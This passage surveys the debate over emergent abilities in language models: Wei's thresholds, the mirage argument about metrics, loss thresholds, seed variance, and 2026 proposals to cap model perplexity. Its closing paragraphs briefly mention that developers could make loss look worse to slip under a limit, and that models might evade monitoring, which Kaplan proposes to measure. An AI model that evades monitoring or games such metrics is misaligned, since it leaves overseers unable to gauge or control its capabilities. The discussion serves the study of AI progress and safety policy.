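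### Wei and colleagues' survey

Later that year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined the idea so that researchers could look for it. They started with a general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and Anderson, as quantitative changes that result in qualitative ones. In their narrower version, they called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

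In practice, they looked for performance that stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. This is narrower than another common use of "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that in the broader sense everything a neural network learns is emergent, because nobody designs it.

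Wei and colleagues collected their examples from published tests of several model families. They measured scale mainly in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used in training. The table lists some of the thresholds they reported.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
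| Judging the meaning of a word in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefiting from written steps in maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from written steps in 8-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

They also examined all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two of them sorted the tasks by hand and labelled a task emergent only when both were confident. They admitted that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and fewer mathematics tasks were emergent than they expected. About 40 tasks fitted none of their categories, often because the results were too noisy.

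The thresholds are less exact than they look. Each is the size of the smallest model in its family to do well, and the families have large gaps between sizes. On a broad test of academic knowledge, for example, Gopher did well at 280 billion parameters, but the next smaller version in the comparison had only 7 billion, so the true threshold could lie anywhere in that forty-fold range.

The word-meaning test is one of the best cases for the argument that scale gives AI new abilities. GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. PaLM later used the same basic design, but scaling it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters greatly improved its result and enabled it to pass.

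Other results in the survey weaken the case that scale gives AI new abilities. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model did not, even though it was smaller and used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. One team found that training models to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon got a similar result with 11 billion. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on how the model is built and tested. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, and do not claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

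### The case that larger models are only more reliable

A year before that survey, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have. Nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling and that a model with a perfect loss would have a large share of human abilities, but disputed how quickly scaling would produce them. If the valuable abilities come only with the last small reductions in loss, no affordable increase in scale will reach them.

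Part of the case was that tests had missed some of what small models could do. On most of the tasks its developers compared, GPT-3 prompted with examples did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. OpenAI had reported that small models answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked for, while larger ones had learned the order. Nostalgebraist gave small models a list of presidents to continue and often found the right name among their top ten guesses. A test that counted only the first guess missed this partial knowledge.

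Nostalgebraist also had a theoretical reason to expect gradual progress. The loss penalises bad predictions heavily. Raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on it by 0.69, while raising it from 50% to 51% lowers it by only 0.02. A growing model should therefore become passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. This explains where improvement lowers the loss most, but it does not guarantee that a model can improve in small steps, since half of a method for adding numbers may be useless. Nostalgebraist conceded that GPT-3's arithmetic was an exception, and later added that early BIG-Bench results showed others.

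Another pseudonymous writer, janus, replied in a comment on the post that a gradual gain in reliability can itself make a sharp practical difference. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Similarly, the surplus of Marx's employer grows steadily until he can reinvest. On this view, "more reliable" and "newly able" can describe the same change, and whether it counts as a change of kind depends on whether one looks at the steps or the finished task.

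Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that scaling would achieve little. This forecast about AI systems was wrong, since by 2026 language models could do research-level mathematics and complete long programming projects. But the claim that scale by itself only makes existing abilities more reliable is harder to judge, because developers have changed much more than scale.

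### Why recent progress does not isolate scale

Since OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models write out much longer reasoning before answering and connect them to tools that run programs or search the web. Any of these methods may explain why a 2026 model solves a problem that GPT-3 could not.

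Even before those changes, compute accounted for only part of the progress. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in compute, with about 40% of the gain coming from algorithms.

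A supporter of scaling could answer that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also ways of using more compute, and that Sutton recommended this when he praised learning and search. That is a fair defence of Sutton, but a weaker defence of the argument that falling loss explains new abilities. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, not accurate prediction of ordinary text, so the smooth fall in loss does not explain an ability that comes from this training.

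To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need models that differ only in size and training compute, with the same kind of data, training method, tools and allowance for reasoning. Comparing two versions of PaLM comes much closer to this than comparing GPT-3 with a model from 2026, so the older evidence tells us more about scale even though it is less impressive.

### Can the scaling hypothesis fail?

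Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims that people call the "scaling hypothesis". The weak one is that loss falls as a power law of compute, and the strong one is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that the weak hypothesis is testable but uninteresting, and that no observation could refute the strong one as people now state it. Branwen uses the same terms differently. His "strong" hypothesis is that simple networks will become intelligent if people make them large enough, and his "weak" one is that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

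Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right that the weak hypothesis is testable, but their version fails. They put the size of the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, and elsewhere give 0.07 as the lower end. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had already measured a compute exponent of 0.050 for language models, which is below both ranges. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin could easily widen the range, but their claim is at least specific enough to be tested.

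A test from May 2026 found a more serious fault in a widely used formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes fitting the Chinchilla loss formula to small training runs and using it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. Its predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute grew. This counts against that formula but not against the broader claim that loss falls with scale. Still, "uninteresting" seems too harsh. Engineers use these curves to plan expensive training runs, and if loss stopped falling, the argument for new abilities would lose its first step.

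The strong hypothesis is as hard to refute as Engels's law, because its defenders can always say that the threshold is still higher, and they can count any new ability as a success. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask researchers to predict particular abilities and register their predictions and measures before they train a model.

A prediction that named the ability and the scale would be testable. For example, someone could predict that models built to a given recipe will answer fewer than 5% of six-digit additions correctly when trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, and more than 80% when trained with more than 10²⁴. Training a model at the larger scale would show whether the prediction was right. But a failure would refute that prediction and not the general hypothesis. Only a long record of predictions would show whether believers in the hypothesis can forecast better than other people.

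Wei and colleagues' wording mostly avoids the apparent contradiction in predicting what is by definition unpredictable. They say that simple extrapolation from smaller models would miss an emergent ability, so someone could still predict it another way, for example by studying how networks learn to add. Researchers could test the claim about extrapolation by giving forecasters the results of all the smaller models and checking how well they predict the results of the next one. If the forecasts were usually accurate, the abilities tested would not be emergent in this sense.

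Advance prediction does less to solve Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's other problem: nobody is sure how to measure the abilities that matter most. Understanding other people's beliefs, for example, is much harder to define than adding six-digit numbers. Tests of this understanding work for humans partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no good reason to expect the same of language models. Researchers who predict a model's score precisely may therefore still learn little about its ability.

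Branwen made one forecast of roughly the right form. From the curves available in 2020, he estimated that models would master WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. He was extending a trend, so he was not predicting an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense. Such a forecast also has to specify the training recipe, because if a much smaller model passes the test after better training, that result doesn't show whether size alone would have been enough.

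## Are the jumps in ability real, or produced by the way they are measured?

The evidence for each ability in Wei and colleagues' survey comes from test scores, which depend on the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the metric. On their account, the models improve steadily, but a strict metric shows little of the improvement until it is nearly complete.

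### How steady improvement can look like a jump

As a model's loss falls smoothly, the probability p that it gives to the correct token rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer to a sum is L tokens long and that the model gets a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model's chance of getting the point is

p^L.

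Token edit distance instead gives partial credit, by counting the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its average is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table compares the two metrics for a ten-token answer.

| Chance that each token is right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
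| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model fixes three of its five mistakes but gains only 11 points on whole answers. When p rises again to 0.99, the model fixes about two more and gains about 80 points. Someone who looked only at whole answers would think the model had suddenly learned to add.

Small tests make this worse because they can miss an ability that a model shows only rarely. A model with a p of 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten.

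Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, more answers are completely right than p^L predicts, so the formula describes the shape of the curve better than its exact height.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3, because they could query it themselves. They asked four versions, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest size when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved steadily when they scored the same answers by edit distance. They also generated more test questions, and found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. The small models therefore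 had the ability, though very weakly, which is a problem for a definition that requires it to be absent. But four models are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

Their second test used BIG-Bench, the collection of tasks that Wei and colleagues had searched. They gave each set of results an "emergence score", which is roughly the total change in performance divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. If five models score 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45, the emergence score is 4, but if they score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45, it is 43. High scores appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In a list that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct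 multiple-choice option.

That 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. Rescoring the same tasks is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA using the Brier score, and the model's jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives the correct option. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only improves from 0.30 to 0.20.

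In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that process images. One family of small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced similar jumps in networks that recognise handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network got several characters in a row right. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

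Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps will appear by chance when researchers search enough combinations of task, metric and model family. The warning is reasonable whether BIG-Bench has about a million combinations, as they say, or 88,000, the product of their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families).

Schaeffer and his colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. They could not query PaLM, so they could not check its result on the word-meaning test, one of the better cases for emergence. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

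### Does partial credit measure the same ability?

Someone who asks a model to add up a bill needs every digit to be right. For that person, the jump in fully correct answers is real, however accuracy on individual tokens changes. The same is true for janus's model with a 100-step task.

Partial credit can also mislead. If the correct answer is 6,912, edit distance gives 6,812 and 6,911 the same score, though one is wrong by 100 and the other by 1. A model could also earn partial credit without learning to carry, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A smooth rise in partial credit therefore doesn't rule out the change Branwen imagined, in which a network stops memorising sums and starts calculating them.

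Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, also finds these abilities notable because nobody specified them. But abilities that grow gradually can be "emergent" in this broader sense too, so this reason does not help to show that there are thresholds.

### Thresholds in loss

Some thresholds remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss did equally well on various tasks, even if one was larger and another had trained on more data. On certain tasks, models began to do well only when their loss fell below a specific value, even under continuous metrics.

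The p^L argument does not easily explain this result. It assumes that a model gets better at the tokens in the answer as its overall loss falls. But overall loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can lower it by improving at other things while still guessing the answers to one kind of question.

Du and colleagues' thresholds are the closest thing in this debate to the turning points on Hegel's nodal line, but the quantity involved is loss (prediction error) instead of model size. A small model trained for a long time can reach a given loss before a large model trained briefly, so the claim becomes that models gain new abilities as they get better at prediction. The comparison held only for models with the same training text, architecture and way of dividing text into tokens, so a threshold found for one developer's models may not apply to another's.

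### Chance differences between training runs

A jump can also come from luck. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and researchers can repeat a run with a different seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks the repeated runs fall into two groups, with some networks succeeding and others failing. Their tasks included multiple-choice questions, grammar and synthetic puzzles that test whether a network can handle longer inputs than those it was trained on.

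To see how this produces jumps, suppose that a network either learns a task and scores 95% or fails to learn it and scores 5%, and that the chance of learning it is 10% for a small network, 30% for a medium one and 60% for a large one. Averaged over many runs, the scores are 14%, 32% and 59%, a fairly smooth rise. But if a researcher trains only one network of each size, the most likely scores are 5%, 5% and 95%, which look like an emergent ability.

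In this example the jump is real for each network, since no network scores 50%. The probability of success is what changes smoothly. Zhao and colleagues saw the same split between successful and failed runs when they used continuous loss metrics, so partial credit does not remove it. They also found that the split can appear abruptly at a certain network size, well below the size at which most runs succeed. Scale therefore matters, but a single successful run does not reliably show where the threshold is.

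This is a particular problem for the largest language models, which are too expensive to train many times. Some of the thresholds in Wei and colleagues' charts might move if the developers repeated the training, and nobody can tell which from a single run.

### Smooth does not mean predictable

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the curves they get with better metrics as "smooth, continuous, predictable". Predictability needs separate evidence, because a curve can look smooth once all the points are plotted and still be hard to extend. Even a good forecast of p, the per-token accuracy, may be too imprecise to predict performance on longer answers. If researchers predict that a larger model will get 90% of tokens right, give or take 5 points, their forecast for getting all ten tokens of an answer right ranges from about 20% to 60%.

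In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues (2025) used results from two earlier projects to examine how well loss predicts task performance. In most cases they found no predictable relationship, even when they kept the training text and the text used to measure loss the same. Performance on some tasks showed no trend, on others it got worse before it got better, and on others it improved suddenly. A relationship that held in one setup could fail in another.

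Lourie and colleagues note that better methods of measurement might fix some of this, and that their two sources might share biases. Their result still supports the part of Wei and colleagues' definition that matters most for planning, which is that extrapolating from smaller models can fail to predict what a larger one will do. But noise and irregular trends can make a forecast fail as easily as a threshold can, so a failed forecast is not by itself evidence of a change in kind.

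### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue about whether loss could be the basis for a safety limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so this model's loss is 0.69.

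Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not say where the first limit should be. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each increase.

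OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of its own models. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the abilities that Stanciuc and Yang Liang (2026) report for each level in DoNews, a Chinese technology site.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
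| Below 0.80 | Newer models | Expert-level cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | Newer models | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Not yet reached | Unspecified new abilities |

This looks very much like a nodal line, but OpenAI matched the abilities to the numbers afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. The forecast for 0.68–0.70 gives a location but doesn't specify an ability. Yang reports that people do not yet have tests for what might appear there, so it would be hard to show that the forecast was wrong.

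Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

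| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, yet they differ by 22 points. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum.

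The same is true of Anthropic's models on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Training compute is not a reliable substitute either. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is much less than outsiders had assumed and under 40 times the compute used for PaLM in 2022.

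Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He used perplexity and release date to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models with public parameters on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's index is based. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov doubts this can be assumed of those models.

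Perplexity has also fallen unevenly over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to scale rather than to time, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later decline.

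Part of the acceleration could come from the test itself, because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results make this less worrying. His estimate hardly changed when he used web pages instead of code, though he studied different models.

Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit might rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that he also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives no probability to some text that does occur, but it could be extremely capable in every other way. Loss therefore has distortions of its own, even though the argument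 about mirages uses it as the smooth baseline against which other metrics look distorted.

Outsiders also cannot rank two companies' models by their published losses, since each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Within one company, with the same data and methods, a lower loss is good evidence of a stronger model after pretraining. But one cannot tell from the loss which abilities the model has or what further training will add.

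Kaplan also proposes tracking a capability score for the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score improves on loss because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. But it is an average over many tests, so two models with the same score may have quite different abilities. A developer who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network still has to test it on that.
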